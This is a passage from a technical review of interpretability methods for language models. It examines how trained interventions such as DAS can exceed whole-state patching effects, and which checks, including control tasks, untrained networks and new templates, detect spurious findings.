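With cross-entropy, the trained direction had an effect clearly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. The starting points, the pairs and the form of the swap were the same, so the loss must account for the differences in the table. Squared error unsurprisingly gives an effect near T, because T was its training target. It is more informative that cross-entropy, the usual loss, gives an effect so far from what the network does when it processes the source prompt.

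Individual CDAS cases vary considerably around the medians, between −0.15 and 1.95 T. CDAS matches the probabilities of all tokens, so it does not have to reproduce the log odds between these two tokens.

Training for ten passes over the data instead of one changed little. Swapping more directions did not remove the excess either. On a names task with twenty different names, the excess appeared only at higher ranks. A single direction reached a median of 0.15 to 0.23 T, as expected for a task with many answers, but sixteen directions reached 1.13 to 1.60 T.

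When some direction can exceed T, training with cross-entropy almost always found one. Of the 28 exceptions, 27 came from sentences where the base's answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability well under 1%. Lowering the score of "ever" further would raise the log odds a great deal, but it would hardly change the probability of the other answer, so it would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss.

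#### Could the excess come from a second feature?

Training might still select a better-isolated feature, if the whole state also carries information that pushes the output the other way. This is possible in CausalGym's agreement tasks, because the source can differ from the base in the noun itself as well as its number, for example "minister" instead of "senators". If the change of noun favoured the base's answer, it would reduce the effect of replacing the whole state.

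Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changes. With cross-entropy, the model medians ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 T on the new pairs and from 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original ones, and all 84 cases were still above T. When only the noun changed, the output did not move on average. This rules out the noun as the cause, though the plural form could still carry some other feature that always changes with number.

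#### Does the excess disappear on new inputs?

A direction that pushes every answer too far will do the same on new examples. On facts from RAVEL, cross-entropy stayed above T on new prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible.

The result was different when the kind of sentence changed. The median effect was 0.45 T on new grammatical constructions, and 0.83 T when a sentiment direction trained on movie reviews was applied to other templates. The excess often disappeared in these tests, but in many cases no direction could exceed T on the new sentences. So the tests do not separate the excess from the part of the effect that the network produces on its own.

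#### Can the angle predict the excess?

On the tasks with two answers, the angle θ, measured on the training pairs, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30. Because this function is curved, it violates the first-order assumption, and removing it closed most of the gap between Gemma-2 and the other models.

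The excess can be larger in larger models. Measured as a multiple of T, the largest possible effect grew by a median of 24 to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. The effect reached with cross-entropy grew by a median of 16 to 29%. The cause is unclear because some of the larger models were also built or trained differently.

### Inside the network

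At an earlier layer, copying the state at one position replaces only part of the information from the base prompt, so the researcher has to measure the whole-state effect at each site instead of assuming it equals T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with cross-entropy to whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. Each site is the last token of one region of a sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 sites (90%), and the median excess at these sites was 0.14 T.

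Copying a state may have little effect alone but a larger one when another word's state is copied too. In a movie review, for instance, "sweet" and "cherished" both convey the sentiment. The researchers therefore also measured how much each site adds when they copy one other region of the same layer, and used the larger value as the reference. DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites. Between 51 and 64% of the total effect of DAS was in excess of this reference, depending on the model and how the effects are summed.

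At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. Still, a map of every site with a significant DAS effect would include sites through which the network sends no measurable information about the answer.

#### How a swap can redirect attention

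One review reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source prompt replaces the positive adjective and verb with negative ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state above "cherished" at layer 10 moves the answer towards "terrible" by 0.09 T. Swapping only the component along the trained direction at the same site moves it by 0.86 T.

Most of the difference comes from attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much it reads from each position. Let a be the gradient of one such score with respect to the state. To first order, the two interventions change the score by

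whole state: a·Δ

part along d: (a·d)(d·Δ)

These are the same expressions as before, with a in place of w. If a is perpendicular to Δ, copying the whole state doesn't change the attention score, but copying only the component along a direction halfway between them raises it by ½|a||Δ|. Later positions then attend more to the patched position than after a whole-state copy. The attention weight can rise abruptly, since a position that receives 1% of a head's attention needs a rise of only about 4.6 in its score to receive half. Patching along a trained direction may raise the score that much when copying the whole state does not.

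To measure how much of an effect depends on such shifts, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run. At "cherished", this reduced the effect of DAS from 0.86 to 0.09 T. Over all 18,221 sites, it removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching at the same site, but only 10% of the total whole-state effect. When the excess was measured against the stronger reference, the share that depended on attention weights ranged from 47 to 56% across models.

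The share also depended on the task. Freezing attention removed a median of 57 to 72% of the DAS effect on sentences about negation or displaced question words, but only 16 to 26% on subject–verb agreement. At the last state before the output, freezing attention removes nothing because no attention layer follows. If the trained part moves the output more than the whole state does there, the difference comes from the geometry of that state alone.

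#### Changing the target

The researchers then changed the loss inside the network as well. When they used a squared error with T as the target, the trained direction's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, similar to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. This makes sense because most sites carry only part of the information, so T is too high a target. When they kept the squared error but used each site's own whole-state effect as the target, the excess nearly vanished.

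A comparison that involved no training on the effect supports the geometric explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz computed the difference of means and the average gradient at each site. With the names tasks excluded, swaps along these two directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the total effect of patching the whole state, while swaps along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. Part of a state can therefore move the output more than the whole state does even without an optimiser. Training produces this result so reliably because the usual losses reward directions of this kind.

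The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the last state. Cross-entropy exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the rank correlation between the predicted and measured excess averaged only 0.62. These errors do not affect the finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching at most sites, since the researchers measured both effects directly, but they do show that gradient calculations cannot replace those measurements.

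### What CausalGym's ranking measures

CausalGym matters here because Arora and colleagues ranked methods by the size of their effects. They turned an older collection of grammar tests into templates for 29 tasks. They then compared seven ways of finding the direction for a partial swap, using 100 new examples per task and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The score is the change in log odds at the best region in each layer, averaged over layers and tasks.

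They also report selectivity, which is this effect minus the effect on a control task with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. The table shows two of the nine model sizes.

| Method | Effect, 410M | Selectivity, 410M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
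| First principal component | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model about three quarters of that effect also appears when the answers are arbitrary. The probe is more selective than DAS at both sizes, and the difference of means is more selective than DAS in the larger model. Arora and colleagues suggest that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. In the one-billion-parameter model, DAS found effects even when the model's weights were still at their initial values.

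Their appendix also contains scores for whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as the reference. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. DAS scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other methods together did so in only 112 of 1,740. When measured by selectivity, however, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task in any model larger than 31 million parameters.

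In their re-analysis, Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code, which they reported to the benchmark's developers. The code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences. This made no difference on ten tasks, but on the other 19 it could make an intervention read the wrong token. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and reran these 19 tasks on the five smallest models, the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS stayed at about two to four times the whole-state score.

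With the correction, the two fitted methods missed little of what the network transfers at a site on these 19 tasks. They scored below DAS mainly because DAS exceeded that amount.

#### Does the mechanism survive?

Arora and colleagues also used DAS to trace how a model handles a sentence such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any". If the sentence starts with "The" instead, it should continue with "some". In their map of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the information about negation moves from "No" to "that" in early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to the main verb in later ones. Earlier in training, the information went more directly to the end of the sentence. The intermediate stages appeared abruptly over the first few thousand training steps.

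Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map of the final model with whole-state patching and found the same path. Patching had its largest effect at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. The published explanation therefore does not depend on the trained part having a larger effect than the whole state.

But DAS also kept a large effect at "No" long after the information had moved to other positions. In layers 6 to 8, it moved the output by 1.1 to 1.4 T, while whole-state patching moved it by at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of this DAS effect. Someone who relied on the DAS map alone would conclude that the model still used the state above "No" in those layers.

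The evidence is weaker for another published result above 100%. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that patching a trained sentiment direction at every position of a layer restored 109.8% of a logit difference in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Copying the whole state at every position restores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but their interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, only one direction came close to clearly exceeding 100%. It restored 198.8%, but whether its interval excludes 100% depends on a correction for the small number of prompts.

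### Comparing a trained effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps wherever a researcher reports a trained effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region, and keep the larger value. At the last state before the output, this is simply T.
2. Divide the trained effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
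3. If whole-state patching has no clearly positive effect but the trained intervention does, do not treat the trained effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise measuring the trained effect again with attention frozen. The comparison needs no gradients and at most five changed runs per test pair, apart from the runs needed to choose the other region. The movie review gives a range of results, with effects in units of T:

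| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A ratio below 1, as for "sweet" at layer 2, is not evidence against a direction. The reference in that case may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another word, while DAS patches the site alone.

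The comparison requires log odds because IIA can fail to show an excess. At the last state, the median IIA was 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy, depending on the model, and 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching. These ranges are close, but the effects in log odds differ by a factor of about two. The difference in IIA is easier to see inside the network, where whole-state patching changes fewer answers. At more than half of the sites with an excess, DAS also had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching.

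### Where the comparison stops working

A ratio of 1 shows only that an effect is the same size as the whole-state effect. The disputed direction in the three-neuron network has a ratio of 1 even though it includes a dormant neuron, and using the whole-state effect as the training target would not exclude it either.

The measurements also leave large gaps. All the models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Inside the network, the researchers trained only single directions, and they tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three tasks. Their reference could miss effects that need three regions together or that are carried by a region's earlier tokens, which would make the excess look too large. They tested swaps but not added steering vectors, and whole-state patching may be a poor comparison for those vectors.

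Whole-state patching is the right reference only when the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, as it was in all these tests. Many DAS experiments, including those on RAVEL in its original form, change one variable and keep another, so copying the whole state also replaces the variable that should stay the same.

On such pairs, a correct swap can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In the two-neuron network that computes 2a + b, take a base with a = −1 and b = 1 and a source with a = 1 and b = −1. Transferring only a should raise the output from −1 to 3, whereas copying the whole state raises it only to 1. The rest of the state counteracts the change in a because it carries b, which should stay fixed under the hypothesis. Anyone following the three steps would wrongly attribute half of the correct effect to the training objective.

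For these hypotheses, the reference has to come from the causal model. Mueller and colleagues already use such a reference in their names task, where the squared error penalizes overshooting the causal model's prediction as well as falling short of it.

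## Which checks separate a found mechanism from a supplied answer?

Whole-state patching shows how much of a trained effect is excess, but not whether the rest comes from the network. The intervention may have memorised its labels, copied a finished answer, computed the task in its alignment map or used a dormant pathway. Researchers have several other checks for these problems, some first developed for probes. Most repeat the analysis in a setting where there should be nothing to find. If the score hardly drops there, the original score is not good evidence of a mechanism in the network.

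### Control tasks

A probe that labels words correctly may be reading the labels from the network's states, or it may have learned to do the labelling itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well a probe can learn a task by itself. Its main example is a probe that assigns each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

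1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tags' frequencies in real text.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels.
4. Compute selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. It can only guess the tags of words that were not in the probe's training data.

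| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it memorises far more of the random ones. Shrinking it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduces its accuracy, so the larger probe had much more capacity than the task required. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

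Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy is 97.2 on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained network that receives ELMo's word embeddings. The second layer barely improves on the untrained network in accuracy, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify individual words less easily from the second layer, so it has to rely more on what the network has computed about them.

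A control with arbitrary labels has to test for the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to predict whether patching with a state will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. The real probes scored higher than the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they must detect something besides position.

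In their control for interventions, Arora and colleagues replaced the answers "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give". They had reason to suspect DAS, because Wu and colleagues had already obtained substantial effects from a variant of it with irrelevant labels. The control measures how far training can push the output towards words unrelated to gender. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, it doesn't require the intervention to memorise which name belongs to which class, because all the names that called for "he" now call for "dog". To test for memorisation, a researcher would also have to shuffle the names between the two classes.

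Neither version detects a copied answer. A swap that copies the pronoun after the model has chosen it will produce "she" rather than "dog", so it fails the control task and looks highly selective.

A map that computes the task itself can also pass the selectivity check. The RevNet in the equality experiment could memorise only a small table of labels, so it would probably fail a large control task. Its selectivity would then be high even though it had computed the comparison itself.

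*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also questions what the control score measures. It points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. In part-of-speech tagging, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the two tasks differ in ambiguity as well as in whether their labels are meaningful.

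*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity, the score on real tags minus the score on random ones, seems misleading. Its prompting-based probe predicted 74.48% of the random tags correctly, less than 20 points below its score on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Subtracting the random-tag score assumes that it is due entirely to the probe. If that were true, the probe should learn random tags equally well from any states, including those of an untrained network.

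### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, to show how easily this produces false findings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and compare it with what the same method finds in networks that lack the mechanism. The simplest comparison resets all the weights to random values, repeats the analysis on B such networks, and computes

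p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing a probe on that many networks takes little compute, but DAS requires training a new intervention on each one. At Wu and colleagues' 1.5 hours per Alpaca alignment, that would take 30 hours on one A100.

The paper tries the test on three kinds of probe, each with 100 random networks:

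- **Sentiment in film reviews (BERT).** Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none scored significantly higher than probes on randomly reset networks.
- **Parts of speech (BERT).** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M).** Here the random networks kept the trained word embeddings. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. In the last layers of the trained model, the probe did significantly better than in the random ones.

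BERT may have information about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Much of the score can come from the words themselves, as with Cao and colleagues' masks on reset layers, so only the improvement over the random network is evidence of what the layers learned.

These experiments concern probes, but the same comparison with untrained networks exposed flexible alignment maps when Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models. The comparison also detects memorised labels, because random states are usually distinct enough for a lookup table. It misses a copied answer, because an untrained network has computed no answer to copy, so the swap fails there as it would for a real mechanism. A flexible map may also pass if it needs information that only trained states contain but uses it in a way the network does not.

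The usefulness of a random-network control also depends on which weights the researcher resets. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 depends on later attention heads that read the position signal. A completely random network has no such heads, so the trained direction would probably look genuine by comparison. Makelov and colleagues used a better control, a random MLP inside an otherwise trained network, which kept those heads in place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of partial reset as one of several options, along with shuffled labels and partly trained networks.

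#### Explanations as hypotheses

The paper's statistical proposal goes beyond random networks. It asks researchers to state which questions an explanation e should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. The explanation's error is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

IIA is the special case where each question is an interchange intervention and D is 0 for a matching output and 1 for any other, which gives IIA = 1 − L. An IIA is an estimate from a finite sample, so it needs an error range. For example, an IIA of 85% on 100 independent test pairs has a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 92%, not counting variation between training runs.

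Even a narrow interval would not single out one explanation. In the paper's example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node alone still gives the right output when a researcher sets the other to zero. A test that switches off everything outside a proposed circuit therefore accepts A alone, B alone, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

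Interchange interventions separate these explanations. When X is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, swapping only A leaves the output at 1, because B has not changed. Over the four possible pairs of base and source, swapping A or B alone gives an IIA of 75%, and swapping both gives 100%. The right test is obvious in this network, but in a large one, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish two mechanisms. A high IIA for one hypothesis also does not rule out an equally high IIA for an incompatible one.

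### Training at other sites

If an intervention at a chosen site controls some behaviour, researchers often conclude that the network represents that behaviour there. Wang and Veitch tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (ICLR blog track, 2025) by training edits at random sites, and found that these worked equally well.

Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method for making Alpaca more truthful, which trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 heads where the probe best separates truthful from false answers, and adds a fitted vector at each. They compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. Intervening on the selected heads produced much better answers, as measured by the product of truthfulness and informativeness scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of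 the random sets had no noticeable effect.

They then replaced the fitted vectors with trained ones. In each layer, the edit adds

(a·o) Σ_h W_h b_h

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h holds the output weights of head h, and b_h is the vector added at that head. The researchers trained a and b on pairs of truthful and false answers, with the loss

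(g − 1/(2τ))²

where g is the amount by which the edit raises the log odds of the truthful answer over the false one. They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set the target for g between 5 and 1. The loss penalises overshooting, so it doesn't reward ever larger effects.

Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an edit to all the heads. But trained edits at the random sets of heads were often just as effective, even though the same sets had performed poorly with fitted vectors. Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of these matched the edit to all the heads, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

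The single-head edits are only partly local, because b is restricted to the chosen head but the strength a·o can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. A constant strength would have been a stricter test. Wang and Veitch mention that option but keep the flexible version to get as close as possible to the best edit. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, which may be easier to change from many sites than the answer to a particular question.

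Neither point makes the original inference valid. If success at the chosen heads were evidence that they contain truthfulness, equal success at random heads would be evidence that those heads contain it too. The chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model only had to rank given answers, so they may have a special role in how the model scores answers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had earlier compared location and editing for individual facts. They used causal tracing, which restores states after adding noise, to estimate where the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J carries each of 652 facts. They then used ROME to write a false version of each fact into one of nine layers.

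If tracing identified the best place for an edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

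Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and restoring them after noise, using four editing methods in all. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more room for improvement, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Setting states to zero instead of adding noise led to the same conclusion, so the known problems with noise are unlikely to explain the result.

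Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. An edit to one layer can then override information that the model carries in another. They conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing may correctly identify where the information travels, but a successful edit does not confirm this.

For DAS, the most useful comparison is a site that the relevant information cannot have reached. Wu and colleagues used such a site as a control in the price game: the token just before the amount. Success at other sites is harder to interpret, because a network can hold the same variable in several places. Training at other sites also will not reveal a copied answer, because most of them do not contain the answer and the swap will fail there.

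*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a weaker comparison, reporting the effect of DAS only as the margin above a leakage baseline and a random subspace. This removes the effect a swap has without training. But the random subspace is itself untrained, so the margin can still include whatever training supplied.

### New names, templates and tasks

The most common check is to test the intervention on examples outside its training set. Mueller and colleagues go further in their names task by keeping a private test set with entirely new names and objects. Researchers upload their trained interventions and never see these sentences, so they cannot tune a method to them.

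Testing on new names shows whether the intervention has tied labels to particular words. Sutter and colleagues' RevNet had done so on the untrained Pythia model, and it failed this test. An intervention that copies the answer still passes, so the researcher also needs pairs in which copying gives the wrong label. Dormant pathways and excess can also persist on new examples, as they did in GPT-2's MLP and on the RAVEL facts.

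#### Predicting the network's mistakes

A variable that the network really uses should also help to predict when the network will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with an instruction-following version of Llama-3 8B. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

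1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to locate a variable, such as whether an amount lies above the lower bound.
2. Run the model on a new kind of prompt, for example one with lira signs instead of dollar signs.
3. Copy the variable's value from this run into several runs on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the changed runs give the counterfactual label. If they rarely do, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is wrong.

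Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe they trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a correctly answered prompt above a wrongly answered one, so guessing scores 0.50. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants.

| Change in the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
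|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price game, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City facts, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests on new kinds of input. On ordinary prompts its advantage was much smaller, and in the price game the last-token probe did better. So the located variables were most useful on new kinds of input, where a feature that only correlated with correct answers is likely to stop predicting them.

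Prediction also provides information that IIA does not. Sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this did not hold once IIA was close to 100%. Some sites in early layers also had a high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the more predictive of two sites with similar IIA. But poor prediction does not prove that a variable is false, because the model may compute it correctly in an early layer and make its mistake later. Huang and colleagues explain the early-layer sites this way.

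The label determines which leaks this test can detect. In the simplest version, the label is the model's own answer to the new prompt. A swap that copies this finished answer will match the label whether the answer is right or wrong, so the number of matches has no predictive value.

A map that computes the task itself would do very well in this version. It would supply the right value even when the model had gone wrong, so disagreement between the changed runs and the model's answer would reveal the error. If the label were the right answer instead, the same map would match it every time and predict nothing. This is less of a concern for the linear swaps that Huang and colleagues use, but their test alone is not enough to reassure anyone using a more flexible map.

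### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers don't know the right explanation of an ordinary network in advance, so they cannot tell whether a high score is a false positive. They can avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand, as in the two- and three-neuron examples, or by training a network to contain a chosen structure, such as Mueller and colleagues' known circuit for the names task.

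Such a network is best used to test a wrong hypothesis as well as the right one. If Sutter and colleagues had tested only the algorithm they built into their networks, they would have seen nearly perfect scores from both the linear map and the RevNet, and missed that the RevNet gave the wrong algorithm nearly the same score.

Testing a method on a network whose algorithm is known can expose any kind of leak in the method, but it does not show whether a particular result in Alpaca or Llama suffers from that leak. The test may also be too easy. Interchange intervention training, unlike ordinary training, rewards a network for storing a variable where a simple swap can change it, so linear methods should do well there. Knowing the intended algorithm is not always enough, because the network may have learned other pathways during training. This problem does not arise in a network as small as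 the three-neuron one, where researchers know every weight.

### Which check detects which leak?

In the table, "yes" means the check usually detects the leak when run properly. Whole-state patching has several "partly" entries because it can expose a trained effect at a site where copying the whole state does nothing, but only if the counterfactual label is the source's own answer. The control task with "dog" and "give" has two "partly" entries because it shows how easily training can force an output, but not which pathway the intervention used or how large the effect should be.

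No check reliably detects every leak in a particular result. Of the checks that can be run on the network under study, only whole-state patching reliably detects excess, but it misses copied answers because it also copies them.

| Check | Memorised labels | Copied answer | Map that computes the task | Dormant pathway | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | yes, if the classes are shuffled | no | no | partly | partly |
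| Untrained network | yes | no | often | only if the other layers stay trained | no |
| Training at other sites | yes | no | often | often | no |
| New names and templates | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| Pairs where copying gives the wrong label | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Predicting mistakes on new inputs | yes | yes | depends on the label | no | no |
| Network with a known algorithm | for the method only | for the method only | for the method only | for the method only | for the method only |
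| Whole-state patching | partly | no | partly | partly | yes |
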